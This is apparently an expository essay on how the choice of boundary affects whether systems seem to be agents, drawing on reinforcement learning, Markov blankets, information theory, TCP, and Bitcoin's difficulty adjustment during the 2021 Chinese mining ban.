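The boundary of a computer program can also be drawn in more than one place. A program that learns to play a video game typically receives a picture of the screen, shrinks it to save computation and passes it through the layers of a neural network, which estimates how many points each move will eventually earn. We can treat the shrinking as the agent's work or as part of the game. We can also draw the line further in, so that only the last few layers of the network belong to the agent. Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, points out that the program behaves the same way wherever we draw the line.

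However, the boundary can affect what we are able to prove about the program. In Jiang's example, situations A and B are equally likely and there is only one possible move, which earns 1 point in A and nothing in B. The program can't tell A from B, so it predicts 0.5 points in both. If we count A and B as two states of the environment, each prediction is wrong by 0.5, and the average squared error is 0.25. With unlimited data, a standard theorem then guarantees that the program's average score will be at least the best possible average minus twice the square root of this error:

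*0.5 − 2 × √0.25 = −0.5*

If we draw the boundary further in, at a point where A and B already look the same, the environment has only one state, with a random reward that averages 0.5. The program's prediction is now exactly right, and the theorem guarantees a score of 0.5. The program averages 0.5 points with either boundary. Jiang responds by proving a different theorem, whose assumptions and guarantee are the same for every boundary. This suggests more generally that a conclusion about a candidate system is safer if it holds for every boundary we could reasonably have drawn.

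Many conclusions about organisations depend on where the boundary is drawn. Suppose a firm with 40 employees pays 200 contractors to write its software. If the contractors are outside the firm, it acts by sending out specifications and money, and the finished code is an input. If they are inside, the firm writes the software itself and acts by releasing it. A tax inspector has good reason to exclude the contractors, but someone predicting when the next version will appear should include them, because most of the delays will happen among them. "The firm is slow" could be true of all 240 people but false of the 40 employees. Different questions can have different boundaries, but a single argument has to keep the same one throughout. A manager who counts the contractors as part of the firm when the software works, and as outsiders when it fails, is describing two different systems.

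### Leaving out whatever does the steering

*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* (Samengo, 2017) argues that the choice of boundary can determine whether a system seems to have a goal. A system with a goal reaches the same outcome from many starting points. A self-driving car, for example, can reach a stadium's car park from anywhere in the city, and once it has parked, its position doesn't reveal where it started. But the basic laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the world would still contain that information, for example in a memory or in the heat from the engine. Goal-directed behaviour can therefore appear only when the description of the system leaves that information out.

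Her main illustration is Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature from nineteenth-century physics. A gas fills two chambers with a small hole between them. The demon opens a door over the hole only for molecules moving from right to left, until all the gas is on the left. Suppose there are 100 molecules. At first, each could be on either side, so we need 100 bits to say where they all are. At the end we need none. If we look only at the gas, "it wants to be on the left" is an accurate description. But the demon has recorded where each molecule came from, so its memory now holds the missing 100 bits. The gas and the demon together have lost no information, so they show no sign of a goal.

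The gas even meets the definition of having a goal, since it ends up on the left from any starting arrangement and goes back there if we push some of it to the right. But the boundary leaves out the demon, which does the steering. We can discover this when conditions change. If the demon takes weekends off, as Samengo imagines, then "the gas wants to be on the left" fails on those days, while a description that includes the demon's timetable still works. People can make the same mistake about an exchange rate. If a central bank holds a currency near a fixed rate by buying and selling it, the rate will return to that level after most disturbances. An observer who leaves out the bank might conclude that the market is aiming for that rate, and will be unprepared when the bank runs out of reserves.

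*Agency in Physics* (2020) also connects agency with incomplete descriptions, but there the agent is the system whose physical connections we leave out. For example, physicists often describe what happens to a gas when an agent compresses it. The compression is an interaction with another physical system, such as a hand on a piston, and the description ignores what caused the hand to move. Samengo's agent is instead the part we describe, which seems purposeful because we ignore the rest.

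Samengo concludes that purposeful agents exist only as mental constructs of observers, which is a stronger conclusion than the argument requires. Observers choose the boundary, but they don't choose whether the system inside it reaches the same outcome from many starting points. Samengo partly accepts this, since she says that the world and the observer both contribute, and that people who see intentions everywhere predict badly. A bigger problem is that her criterion is very permissive. Hot tea would count as having a goal because it cools to room temperature from any starting temperature, even though a simple law of cooling predicts this at least as well as attributing a goal does.

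### Markov blankets

Some researchers hope to find a system's boundary in its statistics, so that observers don't have to choose one. Their main tool is the Markov blanket, a concept from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A set of variables is a Markov blanket around a system if, once we know their values, the inside and the outside tell us nothing more about each other:

*P(inside, outside | blanket) = P(inside | blanket) × P(outside | blanket)*

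Suppose a guard in a windowless room learns about the weather only from a screen. The guard is more likely to pack an umbrella when it is raining. But if we already know what the screen shows, learning whether it is raining doesn't help us predict what the guard will pack. The screen separates the guard from the weather. If the guard can also affect the outside, for example by unlocking a gate, the gate's controls must be part of the blanket too.

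The neuroscientist Karl Friston (2013), in *Life as we know it*, divides a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. He argues that any system that persists behind such a blanket will look like an agent. To persist, a system must stay within a limited range of states, as a human body stays near 37°C. Because its inside can respond to the outside only through the blanket, a system that stays within its range must have internal states that on average correspond to what is happening outside, and active states that on average counteract whatever would push it out of range. We can then describe the system as drawing conclusions about its surroundings and acting on them. The theory built on this idea is called active inference.

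Bruineberg, Dołęga, Dewhurst and Baltieri (2022), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, reply that the argument uses "Markov blanket" for two things. Pearl's blankets belong to models, and a modeller uses them to identify which variables can be ignored when estimating others. Friston needs a blanket to be a real boundary between a system and the world, like the membrane of a cell. Finding a blanket in a model doesn't establish that such a boundary exists, unless we add assumptions that don't come from the mathematics.

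Suppose each day's weather matches the previous day's with probability 0.9 and depends on nothing else. If Tuesday is sunny, Wednesday has a 0.9 chance of sun whatever happened on Monday. Tuesday's weather is therefore a Markov blanket between Monday's and Wednesday's, but it isn't a membrane, and Wednesday isn't an agent. Whether something is a Markov blanket also depends on which variables the model includes. If the guard can hear rain on the roof, the screen isn't a complete blanket, but it will still be one in a model that omits sound.

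Some work on active inference assumes the agent's boundary instead of trying to discover it. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) starts by dividing the world into states that belong to the agent and states external to it, then divides the agent's own states into those it has agency over and those it only observes. This is a reasonable way to model something we already regard as an agent, but we can't use it to find where a market or a protocol ends, because the modeller has to supply that boundary at the start.

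Disturbing a system gives better evidence of a boundary than watching it. Doubrovinski (2026), in *Individuality from information and intervention*, proposes a test for simulated worlds made of cells, like the Game of Life. A region is autonomous if changes inside it can be recovered from some later region, while changes to the ring of cells around it have almost no effect there. In some worlds, no region stands out. Under one rule, a cell turns on if an odd number of its four neighbours were on a step earlier. Doubrovinski proves that every region then scores the same on this test as any other region of the same shape. He also measured how much changes to the ring affected the successor of a 4-by-4 region. They had no effect after 8, 16, 24 or 32 steps, so an observer who looked only at step 8 would have found a perfect boundary, but at some other times they contributed up to 16 bits, which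 is as much as the region can hold.

### Carrying information forward

Another approach uses persistence to find the boundary. *The Information Theory of Individuality* (Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues, 2014) defines an individual as something that carries information about itself from the past into the future. Its aim is a method that visitors to another planet could use to identify living things without knowing what to look for. On this account, individuality comes in degrees, and individuals can contain other individuals, as an ant colony contains ants.

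The method uses entropy, written *H*, which is the average number of bits needed to say what state something is in. If *S* is the state of the system and *n* is the time step, the information that the system carries to the next step is:

*I(S at n+1; S at n) = H(S at n+1) − H(S at n+1, given S at n)*

Take a worn light switch that is equally likely to be on or off, and that stays as it is with probability 0.9 at each step. If we know nothing about its current state, we need 1 bit to say what its next state will be. If we know its current state, the remaining uncertainty is:

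*−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits*

The switch therefore carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits to the next step. A system that copies random surroundings carries no information forward, because its current state can't be used to predict what it will copy next.

The formula can mislead when the surroundings themselves persist. If the wind usually blows from the same direction as the day before, a weathervane's position today predicts its position tomorrow, but only because of the wind. Krakauer and colleagues therefore use two further quantities: how much the surroundings add to our prediction when we already know the system's state, and how much the system's state adds when we already know the surroundings. The table applies all three measures to simple two-state systems.

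| System | Information from its own past (bits) | Added by the surroundings (bits) | Added by its own past once we know the surroundings (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn switch that stays as it is with probability 0.9 | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Weathervane in a wind that changes at random | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Weathervane in a wind that stays the same with probability 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Lamp that switches on or off whenever someone presses a button, which happens half the time | 0 | 1 | 1 |

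The worn switch and the weathervane in a steady wind have the same entry in the first column but different entries in the last. We may need to consider a system and its surroundings together, as with the lamp. We can predict exactly whether it will be on next if we know both its current state and the button's, but knowing only one of them doesn't help.

These figures also depend on how far ahead we look. The worn switch carries 0.53 bits across one step, 0.32 across two and only 0.008 across ten. Krakauer and colleagues warn that the regularities they look for may be invisible over very short or very long periods. Someone who studied a firm's daily behaviour could reach a different conclusion about its persistence from someone who compared its behaviour across decades.

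One way to find a boundary is to start with a small system and keep adding variables for as long as this improves predictions of the system's future. Suppose two clerks each have a red or blue ledger and swap ledgers every evening. The colour on one desk today doesn't help us predict the colour on that desk tomorrow. If we count both desks as one system, we can predict both of tomorrow's colours, so the pair carries 2 bits forward and the surroundings add no information. The method therefore puts both desks inside the boundary.

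Adding a variable to a system can never reduce the total information it carries, so the system with the most information would be the entire universe. Even two unrelated worn switches carry 1.06 bits between them. The paper therefore also checks whether a larger boundary reduces how much information the surroundings add. It does for the desks, where the figure falls from 1 bit to 0, but not for the switches, where it was already 0.

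Finding a good boundary doesn't mean we have found an agent. A boulder that falls into one of two hollows and never leaves it carries a full bit of information forward, more than the worn switch does. Krakauer and colleagues accept that persistence isn't enough, so they also look for mechanisms that monitor a system's internal state and correct deviations, and they use these mechanisms to distinguish living individuals from other physical things.

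Predicting a system's future from its past also doesn't tell us what causes its actions. *When is an action caused from within?* (Juel, Comolatti and colleagues, 2019) examines the causes of movement in simulated creatures with up to two sensors, four internal nodes and two motors. The creatures evolved to catch falling blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Internal nodes made up a larger share of the immediate causes of movement in creatures with one sensor than in creatures with two, which is what we would expect if creatures that can see less rely more on memory. The one-sensor task was hard, however, and the comparison used only the 11 populations out of 50 that had learned to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time. The study also takes the creature's boundary for granted by treating the sensors as the route through which the outside world influences it.

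### When all the parts change

Markets, languages and firms outlast their members. The ship of Theseus is the classic puzzle about this. Sailors replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the originals remain. Someone then builds a second ship from the old planks. The puzzle is which of the two is the ship of Theseus.

Doubrovinski answers by asking what a change would affect. If we had altered the original ship before the repairs began, the change could have affected both later ships, one through the hull and the other through the old planks. Once the planks have been removed, a change to either set of materials affects only one of the ships. One individual has therefore become two, as when a cell divides, and there is no further fact about which of them is the original. Comparing the two ships wouldn't help, because even perfect copies are different individuals if a change to one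 doesn't affect the other.

Doubrovinski requires change to be gradual and later stages to preserve the effects of changes to earlier ones. Without the second requirement, a chain of similar stages could lead almost anywhere, because an empty patch of a simulated world closely resembles the empty patch beside it a moment later. He notes that Krakauer and his co-authors' method has difficulty with the replacement of parts because it follows a fixed set of variables. For a firm, we can partly avoid this problem by choosing variables that describe roles, such as "what the chief accountant does", which still refers to something after the current accountant has left.

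A whirlpool behind a rock replaces its parts much faster than the ship does. Water passes through it in seconds, while its shape may last for years. We can predict the whirlpool from the current and the shape of the riverbed without supposing that it has a goal. Candle flames and bakery queues also replace all their parts. Turnover shows that a pattern doesn't depend on particular parts, but it doesn't explain what keeps the pattern going. An agent doesn't need turnover either, since a robot could pursue a goal for its whole working life with its original parts.

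If a firm with 1,000 employees replaces a randomly chosen fifth of its staff every year, about 107 of the original employees are left after ten years, about 12 after twenty, and eventually none. If the firm still answers complaints within two days and refuses to sell on credit, something other than the original employees has preserved these habits. New employees may have learned them from colleagues, manuals or software. But if every firm in the industry does the same because the law requires it, the firm resembles the weathervane in a steady wind. We would have to compare it with other firms under the same laws to find out whether its own past makes a difference.

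Whether a firm is still the same firm also depends on why we are asking. An investor can buy a dormant company, keep its registration number and replace its staff and business. A creditor with an old claim should treat it as the same company, because in law it is. A supplier who wants to know whether the company will pay on time should ignore its payment record from before the purchase.

We can learn more about a system by watching how it responds to damage. Suppose two firms have sent out their invoices on time for twenty years, and half of each firm's accounts department resigns in the same week. One firm advertises for replacements, raises the pay when nobody suitable applies, and borrows staff from other departments in the meantime. Its invoices are soon back on schedule. At the other firm, nobody takes charge of the problem and the invoices stop. Their records before the resignations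 were identical, so we could not have told from them which firm had a way to maintain its performance.

Recovery doesn't prove agency either, so we also need to know what does the repairing. When we break up the whirlpool with a paddle, the current and the rock soon restore it, and both are outside any boundary we would normally draw around it. They also restore it the same way every time, so if we move the rock, the whirlpool is gone for good. The firm's own employees, by contrast, find its new accountants and can try a different method if one fails. We likewise need to know who or what makes up for the loss when a payment network keeps running after many of its operators leave.

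Boundaries in Doubrovinski's simulated worlds may also need repair to be meaningful. A membrane made of ordinary cells almost always breaks open when those cells change at random. If the rules of the world make the membrane unbreakable, the boundary exists only because the programmer put it there. He suggests that an interesting case would need a membrane that can break and then recovers, but nobody has yet built a world in which such membranes provably distinguish the regions they enclose.

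### Entities and agents

Whether something lasts through time as a single thing is a separate question from whether it is an agent. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, calls anything that lasts in this way an entity. An agent is an entity that also perceives, acts and pursues goals.

For Biehl, an entity is a pattern spread across space and time in which every part makes the other parts more probable. The intuition is that we very rarely find part of a living organism without the rest. To test a pattern, we divide it into parts in every possible way and calculate for each division:

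*log₂ [P(whole pattern) / product of P(each part)]*

The lowest result is the pattern's score, and the pattern is an entity if the score is above zero. For example, the worn switch has a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.405 of being on for three steps in a row. If we separate the first step from the other two, the parts have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.45, which multiply to 0.225. The whole pattern is 1.8 times as probable as that, which gives a result of 0.85. Every other division gives at least as high a result, so the three steps form an entity. If we add an unrelated coin toss to the pattern, separating the toss from the switch gives exactly zero, so the larger pattern is not an entity, even if the coin and the switch are side by side.

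Including time in the pattern helps when it is hard to tell which object is which. In the Game of Life, small patterns called gliders move across the grid. A method that identifies objects separately at each moment must match the objects at one moment with those at the next. If two gliders collide and one emerges, there may be no good way to decide which of the two it is. Biehl points out that Friston's 2013 account of Markov blankets has this problem too. His own method scores the whole history at once, so it doesn't need to match objects between moments. It also allows an entity to move from one set of cells to another, which a fixed list of variables can't represent.

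The method is far from ready for use on a firm or a market. Biehl calculates entities only for very simple systems with two variables, and says that larger systems would require major approximations. His thesis defines perception and action for entities, but not what it means for an entity to pursue a goal.

Still, the distinction between an entity and an agent is useful without the calculations. Biehl observes that a soap bubble, like an organism, counts as an entity because we hardly ever find half of one, but the bubble is not an agent. We still have to identify the entity first, because we can't tell whether something is pursuing a goal unless we know which perceptions and actions belong to it over time.

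## Sensing, memory, actuators and resources, tested on protocols

A protocol is a set of rules that participants follow to interact. The written rules can't detect or do anything. When people say that a protocol reacts to something, they can only mean the running network, which is the machines that currently follow the rules and the records they keep. We will exclude the owners of the machines from this network for now, because otherwise anything they can sense or do would count as something the protocol can sense or do.

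### From a message format to TCP

Even a running network may not sense anything by following its protocol. Suppose two weather stations agree to send each other the date, followed by the temperature in degrees Celsius. The required format stays the same if the line between them becomes noisy or one of the stations burns down. The stations have thermometers, but the format does not depend on anything happening around it.

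The Transmission Control Protocol, or TCP, which carries much of the internet's traffic, divides data into packets, and the receiving computer acknowledges the packets that arrive. The sending computer keeps a number called the congestion window, which limits how many unacknowledged packets it can have in transit at once. In the classic version, the window grows by one packet after each round trip without a loss and halves when a packet goes missing. A sender with a window of 20 that loses a packet drops to 10 and needs ten successful round trips to get back to 20. Engineers introduced rules of this kind in the late 1980s, after congestion had slowed one connection in California from 32,000 bits per second to 40.

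A computer running TCP senses its surroundings, because its window comes to depend on how busy the line is. The window is also a small memory, since past losses affect how fast the computer sends now. But the sensing is crude, because the classic rule treats every lost packet as a sign of congestion, even one destroyed by radio interference. The sender therefore slows down on a poor wireless connection even if nobody else is using it.

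Suppose two senders share a line that can hold 40 packets. One has a window of 30 and the other a window of 10, and both lose a packet whenever the line is full. They halve their windows to 15 and 5, then each adds one packet at a time until they fill the line again at 25 and 15. After the next loss and recovery they are at 22.5 and 17.5. The gap between them has shrunk from 20 to 10 to 5. Neither sender has any record that the other exists, though we might describe the network as wanting to treat its users fairly. If someone installs a program that never halves its window, that program will take most of the line, and nothing in the rule will stop it.

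### Bitcoin's difficulty rule

Bitcoin's rules control how quickly miners can add blocks, which are batches of payments, to the shared record. To add a block, a miner's machine must find a number that gives a rare kind of result when combined with the block's contents, and the only known method is guessing. A setting called the difficulty determines how many guesses this takes on average. If the difficulty never changed, blocks would come faster whenever more machines joined.

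The intended rate is one block every ten minutes. As Copeland, in *Bitcoin network undergoes largest difficulty drop ever by nearly 28%*, explains, the network therefore revises the difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which takes about two weeks. Each machine calculates:

*new difficulty = old difficulty × (14 days / time taken by the last 2,016 blocks)*

The difficulty can rise or fall by at most a factor of four in one revision. The table shows the difficulty, as a fraction or multiple of its original value, if mining power changes suddenly and then stays the same.

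| Change in mining power | Length of first period | Difficulty after it | Length of next period | Difficulty after that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half leaves at the start of a period | 28 days | 1/2 | 14 days | 1/2 |
| Half leaves after 1,008 blocks | 21 days | 2/3 | 18.7 days | 1/2 |
| Nine tenths leaves at the start | 140 days | 1/4 | 35 days | 1/10 |
| Mining power doubles at the start | 7 days | 2 | 14 days | 2 |

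In this feedback loop, slow blocks lower the difficulty, which makes blocks faster. The loop works slowly because the calculation uses an average. If half the mining power leaves in the middle of a period, the first revision averages a normal week with two slow ones and doesn't lower the difficulty enough. In the third row, the formula gives a tenth of the old difficulty, but the limit allows a drop only to a quarter, so the network needs another 35 days to finish the correction.

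The network detects the change only through the times that miners write on their blocks. Other machines reject a time if it is more than two hours ahead of their own clocks, or if it is no later than the median time of the previous eleven blocks. Errors and lies within these limits get through. The calculation doesn't use the number of miners, the price of electricity or the law, so a flood and a government ban have the same effect on difficulty if they slow the blocks equally.

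### The Chinese mining ban

In 2021, the Chinese government put the rule to an unusually hard test by shutting down the country's Bitcoin mining. *Graphing China's Cryptocurrency Crackdown* (2021) quotes estimates that 65 to 75 per cent of the world's Bitcoin mining had taken place there. According to Copeland, the network's seven-day average fell from 136.47 to 85 quintillion guesses a second after the revision of 13 June. He calls this a fall of 35 per cent, though by his figures it is 38.

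Blocks took an average of 13.9 minutes over the period, so all 2,016 took about 19.5 days. The formula therefore predicts a drop in difficulty to 14/19.5 of its old value, a cut of about 28 per cent. The actual cut on 3 July was 27.9 per cent, the largest in Bitcoin's history. Hashrate Index's *The Hashrace Begins* gives the difficulty as 19.93 trillion before the cut and 14.36 trillion after.

One block took 129 minutes to appear, but this doesn't mean the network had nearly stopped. When blocks take 13.9 minutes on average, there is about a one in six chance that at least one block in 2,016 will take that long, so a rule that responded to single gaps between blocks would often respond to chance delays.

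The cut was smaller than the fall in mining power because machines went offline during the period, not all at its start. At 85 quintillion guesses a second, blocks would still have taken about 12 minutes at the new difficulty. The next cut was only 4.81 per cent, which implies that blocks had averaged 10.5 minutes, so some mining power had probably come back by then. It brought the difficulty to 13.67 trillion. The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021) reports that this was the fourth fall in a row and left the difficulty 45 per cent below its May peak of 25.05 trillion.

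By mid-July, then, blocks were arriving at close to the intended rate with little more than half of May's mining power. The rules set no target for the number of miners, and the reward for adding a block stayed the same throughout. Someone who reasoned that "Bitcoin wants miners" would have wrongly expected the network to act to get the lost mining power back.

Miners returned because mining was profitable, and by early 2022 the difficulty had passed its old peak. When difficulty falls by 28 per cent, a machine earns about 39 per cent more bitcoin for the same work. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Records Largest Drop in History, Price Jumps* quotes Will Foxley of Compass Mining: "you make more bitcoin if you can stay online". Hashrate Index reports that earnings rose from $0.23 to $0.33 a day for each trillion guesses a second. Hashrate Index's *Bitcoin Difficulty Adjustment Experiences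 28% Drop, Largest Ever As Miners Exit China* (2021) reports that owners were meanwhile looking for somewhere to plug in machines that needed about 2.2 gigawatts of power.

The software brought block times back towards ten minutes within weeks, whatever the owners wanted. The mining power took months to return, and its return depended on what owners expected to earn. If the price of bitcoin had collapsed at the same time, the software would still have corrected the block time, but more miners might have left.

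### Memory inside and outside the boundary

Bitcoin's memory is its ledger, the shared record of payments. Each block contains a short code calculated from the block before it, so anyone who altered an old payment would have to redo that block and every later one. Each block also has a code for its own payments, calculated with a method that the computer scientist Ralph Merkle described in 1979 (CoinDesk, 2016).

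The ledger affects what the network does next. Machines reject a payment if the ledger shows that the payer has already spent the money, and they use its timestamps to calculate the difficulty. A computer that joins the network today can download the ledger and get the same answers as one that has been running for ten years, so the memory survives even if owners eventually replace every machine.

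The ledger is inside the boundary if the candidate system is the whole network. If the candidate is a single mining machine that gets its information from other computers, most of what it relies on is outside it.

Ants rely on outside memory in a similar way. In many species, an ant that finds food marks the ground with scent on its way home. Other ants follow the scent and add to it. Suppose one route to the food takes two minutes for a round trip and another takes four. An ant on the short route marks it twice as often, so scent builds up faster there and attracts more ants. No ant needs to remember or compare the routes. The scent also evaporates, so the trail fades after the food runs out.

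We can test whether something is a memory by altering only that thing and seeing whether the system behaves differently. If we wipe away a scent trail, the ants lose the route, although nothing inside any ant has changed. If we lay a false trail, ants will follow it to a place that has never had food. A footprint in the same soil also records the past, but it isn't a memory for the colony unless it changes what the ants do.

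Memory stored outside a body can be easier to damage or manipulate than memory inside one, because others can reach it. Bitcoin's designers dealt with this by having many machines keep copies and check one another's blocks. Ant trails have less protection, and some other insects follow them to steal food.

### What Bitcoin obtains and what it can do

The network attracts the computers and electricity it needs by paying miners new coins for each block, plus the fees people pay to have their payments included. The number of new coins started at 50 bitcoin per block, and the rules halve it every 210,000 blocks, or about every four years. Since April 2024 it has been 3.125 bitcoin per block, or about 450 bitcoin a day.

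But power companies don't usually accept bitcoins for electricity, so miners typically have to sell some of theirs. The rules fix how many new coins there are, but not what people will pay for them. Bitcoin therefore acquires resources only as long as people outside the network are willing to buy its coins.

The network's only direct power is to change its own ledger. Any effect on the wider world, such as the building of a warehouse full of mining machines, happens because somebody wants a ledger entry. We can call miners its actuators only in a weak sense, because they haven't agreed to act on Bitcoin's behalf and are free to switch off their machines. Under the rules, miners can earn rewards only for work that other machines can check, which in practice means guessing numbers and assembling valid blocks. During China's ban on mining, for example, the network had no way to hire a lawyer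 or lobby an official. Some bitcoin owners could have done so, but only with their own money.

### Whether Bitcoin is alive

Merkle (2016), in *DAOs, Democracy and Governance*, calls Bitcoin "the first example of a new form of life". He says it lives because it can pay people to keep it alive, because anyone can run a copy of its code, and because the copies constantly communicate and discard any corrupted copy. If people stopped wanting its service, it would have nothing to pay them with and would stop running. Merkle also considers Bitcoin the prototype of the decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), which follows rules in software that many computers run together. He expects later DAOs to be able to pay people for any kind of work.

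Merkle is right that Bitcoin is hard to stop. He claims it would keep running if a nuclear war destroyed half the planet. If the war removed half the mining power and the surviving machines could still communicate, the network would run at half speed for up to 28 days and then return to normal speed (first row of our table).

He also says that Bitcoin can't be changed. In one sense this counts against the comparison with an organism, because it means the network can't improve its own methods. People chose the ten-minute target, the 2,016-block period and the factor-of-four limit. The network adjusts the difficulty to meet the target, but it has no procedure for deciding that a five-minute target would be better.

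People can change Bitcoin's rules, as a long dispute over block size shows. The software had limited each block to one megabyte, which allowed only a few payments a second. As Bitcoin became more popular, some users and companies wanted bigger blocks. Others objected that a larger ledger would be too expensive for ordinary people to store and check. In May 2017, companies with more than 80 per cent of the mining power backed a compromise that would first change how blocks store data and then double the limit. The storage change took effect in August and made room for more payments. In November, the organisers of the second step called it off because too many users opposed it.

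One group didn't wait for the outcome and started a separate network, Bitcoin Cash, on 1 August 2017, with the same ledger up to that date and a block size limit of eight megabytes. Its founders expected to have few miners at first, so they added a rule that reduced the difficulty by 20 per cent whenever six blocks took more than 12 hours. Miners learned to leave until the difficulty fell and then come back, which made blocks arrive in bursts. The developers replaced the rule that November. They had anticipated a problem, seen their solution fail and tried another, none of which the network could have done by following its rules.

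A defender of Merkle could count developers, miners and users as part of Bitcoin, which would then be able to rewrite its own rules. *Bitcoin, a DAO?* (2026) takes a similar approach, treating Bitcoin as a possible organization without a legal entity and examining its governance, adaptation and collective intelligence. This is a reasonable way to study how Bitcoin changes over several years. But this larger Bitcoin consists partly of people who disagree with one another, and it is no longer software that pays outsiders to keep it alive.

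### The argument that the protocol does nothing

Someone could object that even the difficulty rule isn't really something Bitcoin does, because people and their machines do all the work. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed an argument of this form about minds and brains, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* describes a version about social groups. Applied to Bitcoin, it runs:

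1. The network can't change unless something changes in what its participants and their machines do.
2. What they do is sufficient for every effect that people attribute to the network.
3. If one thing is sufficient for an effect, nothing distinct that depends on it is also a cause of that effect.
4. The network is distinct from the particular acts of its participants and machines.
5. Therefore, the network doesn't cause anything.

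The third premise is called the exclusion principle. We could avoid the conclusion by rejecting the fourth premise and identifying the network with those acts. But this is hard to defend, because the same network could have existed if different people had joined it.

List and Menzies, in *Non-Reductive Physicalism and the Limits of the Exclusion Principle*, reject the third premise instead. They argue that a cause has to make a difference to its effect, so being sufficient for the effect is not enough. This means that in all relevantly similar situations, the effect occurs if the cause is present and does not occur if the cause is absent.

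Their main example is a pigeon that has learned to peck at red objects and nothing else. It sees a crimson target and pecks. The crimson color was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a scarlet target. Being red made the difference, even though the target was red only because it was crimson. Similarly, if a drug cures patients at any dose of 150 milligrams or more, a patient who took exactly 150 milligrams recovered because the dose was at least 150, not because it was exactly 150.

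We can apply this test to Bitcoin's difficulty cut of July 2021. Difficulty fell by 27.9 per cent because the network as a whole took about 19.5 days to find 2,016 blocks. If it had taken 14 days, there would have been no cut. The exact sequence in which particular machines found the blocks was also sufficient for the cut, but the cut would have been the same if two miners had swapped places in the sequence. The difficulty rule makes a difference too. In 2017, many of the same machines could mine both Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, and they produced blocks in a very different pattern under Bitcoin Cash's rule.

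List and Menzies call a causal relation like this realization-insensitive, meaning that the effect would still have occurred if the underlying details had been slightly different. But sometimes the details matter. If the pigeon pecks only at crimson, the cause is crimson rather than red. Similarly, to explain why the plan to double the block size ended when it did, we should look at the organisers who called it off. We have to decide case by case whether the network or its participants made the difference.

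List and Spiekermann (2013) extend the idea to politics in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*. They suggest that the Copenhagen climate summit failed partly because it had many parties and no common interest. It would probably have failed for the same reason with somewhat different delegates, so a full account of what each delegate thought and did would miss this cause.

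Kim can reply that he means something stronger by causation, that a real cause must produce its effect and only the machines do that. List and Menzies answer that nobody has explained clearly what this production is. If it means only that the effect reliably follows, then a man who takes a contraceptive pill causes himself not to get pregnant. They have a good case, at least for anyone who wants to predict or influence a system, because that person needs to know what would happen if something were different.

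Their test depends on which situations count as relevantly similar, which they accept varies with the context. For example, the result depends on whether, if the exact sequence of blocks hadn't occurred, a nearly identical one would have replaced it or the miners would have switched off their machines. In *List and Menzies on High-Level Causation*, Jäger raises two objections to their account and proposes an alternative. He questions whether they have shown that the exclusion principle fails for causes that make a difference.

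Even if List and Menzies are right, they have shown only that a network can be a cause. That doesn't make it an agent, since the redness of the target is also a cause and isn't an agent.

### When the parts of an agent are in different places

*Decomposing Agency* (owencb, 2024) lists four things we generally expect an agent to have: goals, the ability to plan, awareness of its situation and some means of acting. A person usually has all four, but separate systems can also supply them. When a doctor treats a patient in a coma according to the patient's wishes, the patient provides the goal and the doctor provides the rest. Someone who asks an adviser for a plan and then carries it out relies on the adviser only for the planning. A route-finding program can plan a journey without having the goal of getting anyone there.

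Dividing agency this way helps show what Bitcoin lacks. It has a target for how often blocks appear, and its machines can adjust the difficulty to meet it. But it has very little awareness, because its only evidence of China's mining ban was that blocks were slow. The owners of the machines knew about the ban and planned where to move. So perhaps the network and the owners together make up an agent whose parts are in different places.

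The doctor's plans serve the patient's wishes, and an executor has to carry out the wishes in a will, but the owners weren't planning for the network. Miners move their machines to wherever they expect to earn the most. This happened to strengthen Bitcoin in 2021, but in 2017 it led some miners to switch back and forth between Bitcoin and Bitcoin Cash, which disrupted the smaller network. So it isn't enough for all four abilities to be present in or around a system. The planning must serve the goal, and the planner must receive information about the situation and be able to direct the means of acting.

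*Decomposing Agency* doesn't provide a test for when separate parts form a single agent. The same question arises when people connect AI models to tools and stores of memory. One of the paper's authors later commented that it raises many more questions than it answers, and that it has been most useful for avoiding confused assumptions about future AI.

We can make better predictions about Bitcoin by keeping the parts separate. If another government bans mining, we can use the formula to estimate how the difficulty will respond once we know how slowly blocks are arriving. To predict how much mining power will come back, we need to know what the owners can earn elsewhere, what they would pay for electricity, and whether anyone has room for their machines.

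## Goals and adaptation

Bitcoin's difficulty rule brings the time between blocks back to about ten minutes after most disturbances. This outcome is a goal by our definition, because the network tends to reach it from many starting points and despite disturbances. But a ball in a bowl also meets the definition, because it ends up at the bottom wherever we drop it and rolls back if we nudge it. We need finer distinctions to predict what a system will do when something gets in its way.

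### An end state, a target and an aim

When a ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl, the bottom is only an end state. Gravity and friction bring the ball there, and nothing compares its position with where it should be. A thermostat set to 20°C has a target, because it measures the temperature, compares it with the setting and turns the boiler on when the room is too cold. A person who wants a warm room has a represented aim, because they have an idea of the outcome and of what would bring it about, and can use both to decide what to do.

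The setting on an ordinary thermostat arguably represents 20°C, but nothing in the thermostat represents how the boiler affects the room, and this difference matters when we interfere with the system.

| Interference | Ball in a bowl | Thermostat | Person who wants a warm room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudge the ball, or open a window | Rolls back | Runs the boiler for longer | Closes the window |
| Put a warm lamp beside the sensor | Has no sensor | Leaves the boiler off while the room gets cold | Feels cold and moves the lamp |
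| Put a wall across the bowl, or cut off the boiler's fuel | Stops at the wall | Keeps signalling the boiler | Lights a fire |
| Turn the bowl over, or make the heater cool the room | Rolls away | Keeps the heater on and makes the room colder | Turns the heater off |

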